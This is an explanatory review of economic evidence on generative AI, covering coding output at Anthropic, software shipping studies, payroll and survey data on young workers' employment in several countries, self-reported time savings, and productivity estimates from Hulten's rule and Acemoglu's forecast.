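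### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a note of July 2026, Kwa, a METR researcher, estimated what this meant for a researcher's whole output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. The basic formula is

U = M^β

where U is the multiple by which the researcher's output rises, M is the multiple by which code rises, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

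Kwa makes several assumptions:

- A line of code is as useful, and does as much, as before.
- Researchers used to spend half their time coding.
- AI does not help with the rest of the job.
- Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

The simple formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between code and other work, but changing this value has little effect on the estimated rise in output. If the elasticity is 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more of the other work, so researchers move time away from coding. To still merge eight times as much code, they must code about 23 times as fast, which frees enough time for other work that output rises 2.75-fold. If the elasticity is 2, researchers spend most of their time coding, so they need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and output rises 2.9-fold.

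The result is much more sensitive to the share of the job spent coding. If that share were 30 percent, the same formula would give a gain of about 1.9 times, and at 70 percent it would give 4.3 times. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked thought reasonable, and he acknowledges that the figure is very uncertain.

AI may also write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though that estimate is very imprecise. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.8 leaves about 4.4 times as much code. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate of the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times. He doubts the correction should be much larger, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times its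 old level. His central estimate of the gain is about 2.5 times.

AI progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' output, so a 2.8-fold increase in output would speed up progress by less than 2.8 times. Kwa cites one formula that gives an overall speedup of about 1.8 times. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

### From code to finished software

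Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, test how much of the extra code reaches finished products. They follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compare those who adopt AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier. They use the previous year because many people who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. The combined effects of code completion and coding agents shrink at each stage:

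| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

If these developers also used to spend half their time coding, applying Kwa's formula to their lines of code would predict about four times as much output, but releases rose by only 30 percent. A release may contain more than it used to, so this isn't a direct test of Kwa's estimate for Anthropic. It is still a good reason not to treat lines of code as output.

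Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the weak links that also limit other partly automated jobs. In software, these include reviewing code and launching products, which people must still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code AI helps produce and the human work that follows. They also find that more new applications appeared on major app marketplaces from mid-2025, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise. The extra applications may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them.

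Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used company records to study 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code written by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The number of completed work items did not clearly rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. The items did not seem to have become larger either. Code reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more requests for revision, so some of the time saved in writing code went into checking it. Chen and Stratton found no clear change in employment at these firms.

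A newer randomised trial found a similar gap in research. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, gave 400 social scientists free access to it for two months (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). After six months they had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. They were also more likely to use AI to check whether their results were robust (39 percent compared with 28 percent), which may improve papers without increasing their number.

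Anthropic recruited only researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, so nobody in the control group had to give one up. This avoids METR's problem with refusals, but it excludes the researchers keenest on the tools. Many social science projects take longer than six months to produce a paper, so it is too early to tell whether the additional projects will lead to more publications.

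## Employment records since generative AI arrived

The trials of AI tools reveal little about hiring, but payroll records show who joins a firm as well as who stays. The most detailed American records come from ADP, a company that runs payroll for more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks the same ADP clients monthly from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into fifths by AI exposure, mainly using scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023.

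### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the firms they studied rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations ended with 89 young workers for every 100 at the start. They would have had 110 if they had kept pace with the rest, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the shortfall at 19 percent of that number. About half of it reflects growth in less exposed occupations rather than losses in exposed ones. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35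 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10 percent.

Employment of young workers fell in software development and customer support, among other occupations. In the study at a software company, an AI assistant had raised the productivity of novice support agents the most, so making beginners more productive evidently does not necessarily lead employers to want more of them.

The shortfall came from hiring, where a gap between exposed and other occupations opened after 2022. In the ADP data, young workers left exposed jobs less often than before, and the rate fell at least as much as in other jobs. An age group can shrink even if nobody resigns or is dismissed, because about a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year. A firm with 100 of them must hire about 25 a year to keep the number level. If it hires only 20, it has 95 after one year and 91 after two.

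Trends in base pay differed little between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that wages may be slow to adjust, or that AI takes over some expert tasks and some easy ones, with opposite effects on pay. Their records also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are most exposed.

### Automating and assisting

An exposure score doesn't distinguish AI that does a task for someone from AI that helps them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used an index in which Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models as automating a task or collaborating with the user on it. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, young workers' employment grew by about 10 percentage points less. The estimate shrinks steadily with age and is under 1 point for workers over 40. Collaborative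 use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but for workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about 2.4 points higher for each standard deviation.

This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously match the way people use Claude. The evidence is still indirect, since Claude's users are only some of the people who use AI at work, and the classification is based on what they ask for, not on whether their employers then need fewer staff.

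Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on this knowledge, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once they adjust for education, which is hard to separate from codified knowledge. Experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that relationship remains after the adjustment.

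### Government records

The ADP clients in the study differ from a random sample of American employers. They are larger than average, they overrepresent manufacturing and underrepresent retail, and all of them survived the whole period. Government data are therefore a useful check on the study's results.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used official records that link workers to employers. These records give each worker's industry but not occupation, so Tucker compared industries more and less exposed to AI within states. In the most exposed fifth of industries, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent, after statistical adjustment, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries. Hiring fell immediately. The hiring rate, which is hires as a share of young workers employed, had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because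 fewer young workers were employed.

The gap is much smaller in national survey data than in the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the ADP data grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, it grew 2.2 points less, with an uncertainty interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more.

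The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed occupations trailed by 7 points in the ADP data but led by 25 in the survey. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights responses. Without weights, the overall gap in the survey is 4.7 points. Young people may also have found work at small or new firms that ADP's long-standing clients don't represent. The direction of the ADP result therefore has some support elsewhere, but the 19 percent figure can't be assumed to hold for the whole country.

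### Interest rates, remote work and education

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways besides that exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences. The table shows, in percentage points, how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
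|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

The Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, a critique of an earlier version of the payroll study, points to interest rates as an explanation for the decline, since they began to rise eight months before ChatGPT came out. Adjusting for them barely changes the estimates. But the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss what happened to office jobs in 2022. Tucker, using different methods, found that monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment. The shortfall in the ADP data kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

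A hiring slump hurts young people most, whatever its cause, because more of them are looking for work. According to SIEPR, unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. *Class of 2026*, a report from EPI, a think tank that studies low- and middle-income workers, finds that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. It concludes that AI is probably not causing the weakness. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, add that young workers in exposed jobs suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI.

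These are good reasons not to attribute all of young people's difficulties to AI, but they do less to explain why young workers' employment grew by 10 percent in the less exposed occupations of the ADP sample. One possible reason is that more exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later and depend on hiring at that age. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21.

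Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation than the table suggests. It may make employers less willing to train beginners, and it overlaps heavily with AI exposure. Only two occupations that people can do from home fall in the least exposed fifth. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that in France, too, the jobs most often done remotely are the easiest to automate. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied their method as closely as they could with payroll data, and the link remained. Some of the difference may arise because Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined junior workers by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority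 of the role. The payroll study also finds slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference, cutting the gap by half or more. Of the four estimates in the last two rows of the table, only the 9.1 is even weakly distinguishable from zero. If pandemic school closures left recent graduates less well prepared, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few comparisons that could show which explanation is right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment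 as the ends of a range, which seems right.

The pandemic also disturbed these trends before generative AI arrived. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then lost that gain by November 2022. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped there, but the most exposed occupations have since lost about another 17 points in relative terms. This is strong evidence against that explanation, but it does not rule out lasting changes that began in the pandemic, such as remote work.

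Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations within the same firm to account for changes at particular employers. The results pointed in the same direction but changed noticeably after the team improved its data processing. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a short account of the study, they write that this "raises legitimate questions" about AI's role and about how well the results generalise.

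### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

All of these comparisons classify workers by what AI could do in their jobs or industries, without data on whether their employers use it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers about this directly. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, office clerks, lawyers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and jobs up to December 2024.

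About 43 percent of the workers' employers encouraged them to use chatbots, and only 6 percent prohibited it. Workers had often started using them on their own. Even when the employer did not encourage chatbot use, provide a chatbot or offer training, about 41 percent of workers had used one at work. When the employer did all three, 93 percent had.

People who used chatbots earned more than similar people who did not, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged it and 4 percent if not. But they already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so this is the same selection problem as with computers and pencils. After November 2022, earnings and hours changed by almost the same amount for users and non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. There was also no effect among daily users or those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Almost everyone,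 including 97.7 percent of users, thought chatbots had not changed their pay.

Work changed more than pay did. About 17 percent of users with support from their employer had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 8 percent of users without it. Marketing staff wrote and refined prompts, lawyers drew up rules for using AI, and many teachers now had to detect AI-written homework. Some of these are the new tasks that the task model predicts. Others, such as checking homework for AI use, are extra work that AI has caused without obviously producing anything more. Among all users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

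Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Users who switched moved into better-paid work on average, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people get into unfamiliar occupations. But people who have just started a new kind of job may have more questions to ask a chatbot, and moving to a better-paid occupation tends to raise earnings whether or not someone uses one.

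Early-career workers' share of jobs in Denmark fell in several of these occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing, and young Americans saw similar declines. But the share did not fall any faster at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. If the share had fallen by that much more at every workplace that encouraged chatbots, the share across all workplaces would have dropped by about 0.14 points. It actually dropped by about 0.6 points, from about 8 percent. By this calculation, employers' encouragement of chatbots explains at most about a quarter of the decline.

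### How the American and Danish findings fit together

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they make different comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare exposed occupations with others, while Humlum and Vestergaard compare employers within the same exposed occupations. Young people's employment can fall across an occupation even if it makes no difference whether their own employer encourages chatbot use.

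The 2 percent limit on hours is also consistent with large job losses among young workers. If early-career workers hold 8 percent of jobs and a fifth of those jobs disappear, total employment falls by only about 1.6 percent. The survey of individual workers could not include graduates who had not found work, because everyone in it had a job in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024.

The Danish result for early-career jobs is more informative. Losing a fifth of those jobs would cut young workers' share from 8 to about 6.5 percent, but the data are consistent with a fall of at most a third of a percentage point. Compared with other Danish workplaces, those that encouraged chatbots therefore did not reduce their young staff by anything close to the American shortfall.

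The difference in dates explains only part of the contrast. The Danish records end in December 2024, and the American shortfall has grown since then, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. However, the ADP data for 2022 to 2024 already showed a gap of about 13 points.

A more important limit is that the Danish comparison group also used AI, so the study measures the effect of the extra use that comes with an employer's encouragement, not the effect of having chatbots at all. It would also miss employers who never adopted a chatbot but held back on junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. AI may also not be the main cause of any fall in junior hiring in either country. The Danish findings are strong evidence against the simplest account, in which a firm brings in chatbots and then stops hiring beginners, but weaker evidence about AI's effect on the market for beginners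 as a whole.

### Junior staff at firms that integrate AI

In the United States, however, some adopting firms cut junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, or 3.7 percent of the firms, with about 16 percent of the jobs.

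From 2015, junior employment at firms that later adopted generative AI followed the same trend as at other firms. In early 2023 it began to fall behind, and after six quarters the gap was about 9 percent, while senior employment kept to its previous trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this seniority-biased change, by analogy with skill bias. Junior workers left adopting firms less often than before, but hiring of juniors fell much more. Within these firms, junior employment in occupations highly exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent relative to less exposed ones.

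The decline's early start makes it harder to argue that AI had already taken over the work. Few firms could have automated much by the first quarter of 2023, and many of these adopters had not yet advertised for anyone to do it. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring in advance because they did not want to take on people they might soon not need. If so, part of the decline could reverse if AI proves less useful than those firms expected. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead measured each firm from the date of its first advertisement, junior employment began to fall about two quarters later and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters, with no sign of an earlier difference. That timing fits better with AI as the cause, although a firm that hires someone to install AI may also be reorganising in other ways.

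The evidence on firms that adopt AI remains mixed. The contrast with Denmark may arise because the studies define adoption differently, since advertising for an AI specialist is a bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot. But Danish workplaces that encouraged use and also provided their own chatbot and training did not cut young staff either, and Chen and Stratton found no clear change in employment at firms that adopted AI coding tools.

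Even if AI caused the whole decline at the adopting firms, it would explain little of the national pattern. If these firms employ 16 percent of junior workers and cut those jobs by 9 percent, total junior employment falls by about 1.4 percent, assuming junior employment at other firms stays the same.

### What employers ask for

Employers can respond to AI by changing what a job involves instead of how many people they hire for it. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to extract the tasks from 9.4 million American job advertisements published between January 2021 and June 2025. They then judged whether AI could substantially reduce the time each task takes. This gives every advertisement its own exposure score, while most studies give one fixed score to each occupation.

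Suppose half of a hospital group's job advertisements are for analysts, with 60 percent of their tasks exposed, and half are for nurses, with 20 percent exposed. Average exposure is 40 percent. If the analysts' share of advertisements falls to four in ten, the average falls to 36 percent because the mix of jobs has changed. If the mix stays even but the group rewrites the analysts' job so that only half its tasks are exposed, the average falls to 35 percent because the job itself has changed.

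Wang and colleagues find that average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, shifts in hiring between jobs account for 52 percent of the decline, changes within jobs for 39.5 percent, and the interaction of the two for the rest. Shifts in hiring account for 71 percent of the change for senior jobs, while both shifts in hiring and changes within jobs contributed for junior jobs.

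Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar pattern at firms that adopted AI. After 2023, AI-exposed tasks became less common in these firms' advertisements for junior staff but not for senior staff. There was little sign that juniors took over senior work instead. The advertisements therefore offer little support for the prediction from Ide and Talamàs's model that beginners can do more advanced work when AI only gives advice.

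The rise in exposure had ended before ChatGPT came out, so AI cannot explain all of the change in trend. Slower recruitment by technology companies, for example, would also reduce the share of highly exposed advertisements. Advertisements may also leave out tasks that the job involves, as when an employer stops mentioning spreadsheets because everyone can use them, even though the new recruit will spend half the week on them. The study is most useful as a warning that fixed exposure scores miss changes within jobs.

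### France, Canada and Ireland

In France, too, hiring of young people on permanent contracts has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 analysis for the French central bank. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

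That number does not measure jobs lost, because Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer permanent contracts were ending as well. If a company hires ten fewer people in a year and ten fewer leave, it employs as many as before, though the ten who would have been hired are worse off. Firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment, which matches the Danish result.

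The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* finds little evidence that AI has had a large effect on the labour market, but some signs that certain people have more trouble finding work in the most exposed occupations. An Irish government report, quoted by Gizmodo, concludes that employers have adjusted mainly through hiring rather than by displacing existing staff.

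In several countries with different employment laws, entry into work has weakened for young people without a clear fall in total employment. This similarity makes a purely American cause less likely, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause, because remote work spread and interest rates rose in many countries at about the same time.

### How much a null result rules out

Several American studies compare total employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI and find no clear difference. An imprecise estimate can be close to zero and still be compatible with a sizeable loss, so these results don't necessarily show that AI has not eliminated jobs, though people often cite them as evidence of this. Meng and Chen therefore calculated how large a loss would be compatible with the data.

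Meng and Chen start from surveys in which employed Americans reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of those hours. During the period covered by a well-known comparison from the Budget Lab at Yale, workers saved about 36 hours for every 100 hours they spent using AI. If employers had cut an hour of employment for every hour saved, the loss would have been about 0.36 hours per hour of AI use, which Meng and Chen use as a benchmark. They then re-estimate the Budget Lab comparison, and another by Bharat Chandar, one of the payroll researchers, using the government's monthly household survey.

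| | Budget Lab comparison | Chandar comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Early 2022 to early 2026 | Late 2022 to early 2025 |
| Employment in exposed occupations relative to others | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| 95% interval | −5.0% to +7.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% |
| Largest loss per unit of AI time that the data allow | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Loss if all time saved became lost employment | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The null results cannot rule out the benchmark loss, because the data in both comparisons are consistent with a larger one. In the Budget Lab comparison, if all the saved time had turned into lost employment, employment in exposed occupations would have fallen by roughly 4.6 percent relative to others, which is just inside the interval.

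These results are not evidence that AI reduced employment, either. In both cases the best estimate is a small relative gain for exposed occupations, and the intervals extend further into gains than into losses. Even if employers had turned all the time AI saved into job cuts, the loss at current levels of use would have been only about 2 percent of working hours across the economy. Because AI saved so little time in this period, a null result is a poor guide to what will happen if it saves much more.

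The margin between 0.39 and 0.36 is also narrow. In one variant of the Budget Lab calculation, an earlier run excluded full conversion, but it no longer did when Meng and Chen used many more random draws to estimate the interval. They acknowledge that they made several choices about the data after seeing results. They also assume that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score, but in data for 22 broad occupation groups it rises only about a quarter as steeply. If that is true of individual occupations too, full conversion would leave an even smaller difference between them, and the comparisons would be less able to detect it.

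The Danish data are more informative on this question. Meng and Chen calculate from them that job losses were equivalent to at most a third to two-fifths of the time that the extra chatbot users saved. They assume that employers cut only young workers' jobs and that these users saved as much time as the average user.

These limits apply to total employment, so they and the payroll study's finding about young workers can both hold. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, eight of them under 26, and AI reduces the work by 1.5 percent. If the employer dismisses nobody and only cuts junior hiring, the total falls to 98.5, too small a change for either American comparison to detect, while the number of young workers falls by 19 percent, from eight to 6.5.

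## From time saved to national productivity

Meng and Chen's benchmark relies on what American workers say about their own use of AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* uses a quarterly online survey in which people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without it. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, AI use rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent of work hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, when people thought it was saving 2.2 percent of all hours.

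If the time savings are real and all the saved time goes into equally valuable work, American workers now produce about 2.2 percent more per hour than they would without AI.

### How much time, and where it goes

In November 2024 the average user of generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). A third of users reported saving an hour or less, and a fifth reported saving four hours or more.

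The saving per user has hardly changed since then. The share of workers who had used AI in the previous week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, so a total saving of 2.2 percent of hours still comes to about 5.6 percent per user. Total time saved has grown almost entirely because more people use AI. That is surprising given how much the tools have improved, but the survey may miss some of the improvement. Its highest answer is "more than 4" hours, so someone who saves 20 hours a week with an agent counts the same as someone who saves five.

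People are also poor judges of how much time they save, as METR's first trial with developers showed. Small changes to a survey can also affect the estimates. Bick and his co-authors revised their 2024 results after changing the order of the questions, and FRED Blog now puts the starting point for time saved at 1.6 percent, up from the 1.4 percent first published.

Even an accurate figure for time saved would not measure output. The St. Louis Fed notes that workers may take the saved time as leisure on the job if their employers don't know about it. Most Danish chatbot users said they spent the time on other tasks, but Humlum and Vestergaard did not measure what those tasks were worth.

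Industry-level data offer a rough check. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes a St. Louis Fed analysis in which industries that reported saving one percentage point more time had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend. But saving 1 percent of hours should raise output per hour by only about 1 percent. Most of the 2.7 points probably reflects other differences between industries, and the correlation is only 0.32.

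### Hulten's rule

Time saved on cheap work matters less to the economy than time saved on expensive work. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to add up such savings. For small improvements in a competitive economy,

gain in total factor productivity ≈ affected tasks' share of total costs × percentage cost saving on them

If reading invoices accounts for 0.1 percent of all costs and software halves the cost of reading each one, national productivity rises by about 0.05 percent. Even free invoice reading would add only about 0.1 percent, unless firms found many more uses for it once it was cheap. The rule is only approximate when a task's cost falls this much, and the result depends on how easily firms can substitute between tasks, as in the weak-link formula.

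Daron Acemoglu applied Hulten's rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2025. He used four inputs:

1. About 20 percent of the economy's work, weighted by its value, is exposed to AI.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of that exposed work within ten years, which makes 4.6 percent of all work.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of this work by 27 percent.
4. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the total cost falls by about 14.4 percent.

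The exposure figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues' scores, and the 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. The labour saving is the average of the results from Noy and Zhang's writing experiment and the study of customer-support workers.

Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a forecast productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years. Humlum and Vestergaard cite this forecast as less than 0.07 percentage points a year and contrast it with Amodei's prediction that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years.

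The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at Acemoglu's values.

| Input changed | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| AI affects 8.3% of work, as the 2026 survey implies | 1.2% |
| Firms use AI for all exposed work | 2.9% |
| Labour saving of 4%, as estimated for full use at Alibaba | 0.1% |
| Labour saving of 67%, as in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.6% |

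The 8.3 percent comes from the hours workers reported. For every 100 hours they worked in 2026, they used AI in 6.3 and thought it had saved another 2.2. Without AI, the same work would have taken 102.2 hours, and 8.5 of those, or 8.3 percent, would have gone to the tasks where they now use AI. This implies that AI cut the time spent on those tasks by 26 percent (2.2 of 8.5 hours), almost exactly Acemoglu's figure. His forecast looks low because AI has spread further than he expected, and in under four years instead of ten. If workers took half of the saved time as leisure, however, the gain would fall back to about 0.6 percent.

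His assumption that only 23 percent of exposed work would be worth automating is the easiest to doubt. A firm may have to build a computer vision system for each use, whereas an employee can use the same chatbot for hundreds of tasks. But wide availability has not yet led to heavy use. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI on more than 40 percent of job tasks, while at least half use it on fewer than 3 percent. The research paper of the same name, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), also finds that exposure scores explain only about half of the variation in use between workers.

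If firms used AI for all exposed work and also saved 67 percent of its labour cost, combining the two most generous rows, the gain would be about 7 percent. Over ten years that is about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's forecast but still far from explosive growth.

### Better tools, new products and automated research

Acemoglu's inputs come from AI models that are now several generations old, so his estimate may be too low. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. Acemoglu had argued that his estimate was more likely to be too high, because the early trials tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn, where success is easy to recognise. He expected smaller savings in tasks that depend heavily on context,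 such as diagnosing an unusual illness, and allowing for them reduced his estimate to about 0.5 percent. This argument has weakened as agents have begun to complete whole assignments, but it still has some support because agents are unreliable with colleagues and clients in simulated workdays.

A calculation based on existing tasks also leaves out new products. Some of their value would not appear in the national accounts anyway. RAND points out that GDP largely misses the benefit of free services such as search engines and chatbots, and that statisticians understate productivity growth when they miss improvements in quality. Acemoglu replies that some new products do harm. A company that uses AI to make advertising more manipulative may add to GDP while leaving its customers worse off. This is a good reason not to count every new product as a gain in welfare, but not to assume that new products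 add nothing to measured productivity.

Automated research could matter more than either, because it could raise the growth rate for years rather than produce a single gain. Autor presents a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in which growth keeps accelerating if enough research is automated. This happens when the automated share of ordinary production plus the contributions of all fields of technology add up to more than one. A field's contribution is the share of its research tasks that machines do, divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For computer hardware β is only 0.2, so automating a little over a fifth of hardware research would be enough by itself. But the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. If experiments or chip factories hold research back, the threshold is higher.

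Acemoglu left out major scientific advances because he did not expect them to affect output much within ten years. AI is already producing some. Carollo and colleagues cite the use of AlphaFold, an AI system, in protein research, and the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Acemoglu could still be right about the timing, since companies must turn discoveries into products and sell them before productivity rises. His ten-year forecast is therefore a poor guide to the longer run, even if it proves roughly right.

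### What happened with computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth in American output per hour had been slow since the early 1970s, even as companies bought more and more computers.

Productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, by about one percentage point a year. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. Their estimate included both the extra computers, software and communication equipment that workers used and faster progress in making computers. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, adds that the internet helped firms reorganise their supply chains and find customers and suppliers more easily. In 1998, with the boom under way, Paul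 Krugman had predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

One explanation for the delay is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. Firms must reorganise before they can benefit from a new technology, and national accounts mostly don't count reorganisation as output. Suppose an office produces $50,000 of value a week with 1,000 hours of work. It then uses 100 of those hours to redesign its procedures around AI, and output falls to $45,000. Measured productivity falls from $50 to $45 an hour, even though the new procedures are useful. If they later raise output to $60,000, productivity rises by a third, and part of that rise is a delayed return on the earlier work.

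Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of the early stage in Denmark, where employers have spent heavily on training and on checking AI output without any visible effect on earnings or hours. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, describes American firms similarly in an interview for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). He says some have hired people to work out how to use AI and have become less productive for now. Most have not used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10 percent have learned how to get large gains from it.

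The J-curve makes weak productivity figures compatible with large gains later, but it doesn't predict those gains. A useless technology would also lower measured productivity while firms spent time on it. To tell a useful technology from a useless one, economists need to measure the reorganisation or observe firms that have finished it. Computers also took much longer to raise productivity than generative AI has had so far. The productivity surge came about fourteen years after IBM launched its personal computer in 1981, whereas ChatGPT is four years old.

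### The latest productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics release *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with output rising at a rate of 3.7 percent and hours at only 0.1 percent. A single quarter is weak evidence because the quarterly rate swings widely. In 2025 it went from −0.9 percent at the start of the year to 5.2 percent in the third quarter. Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

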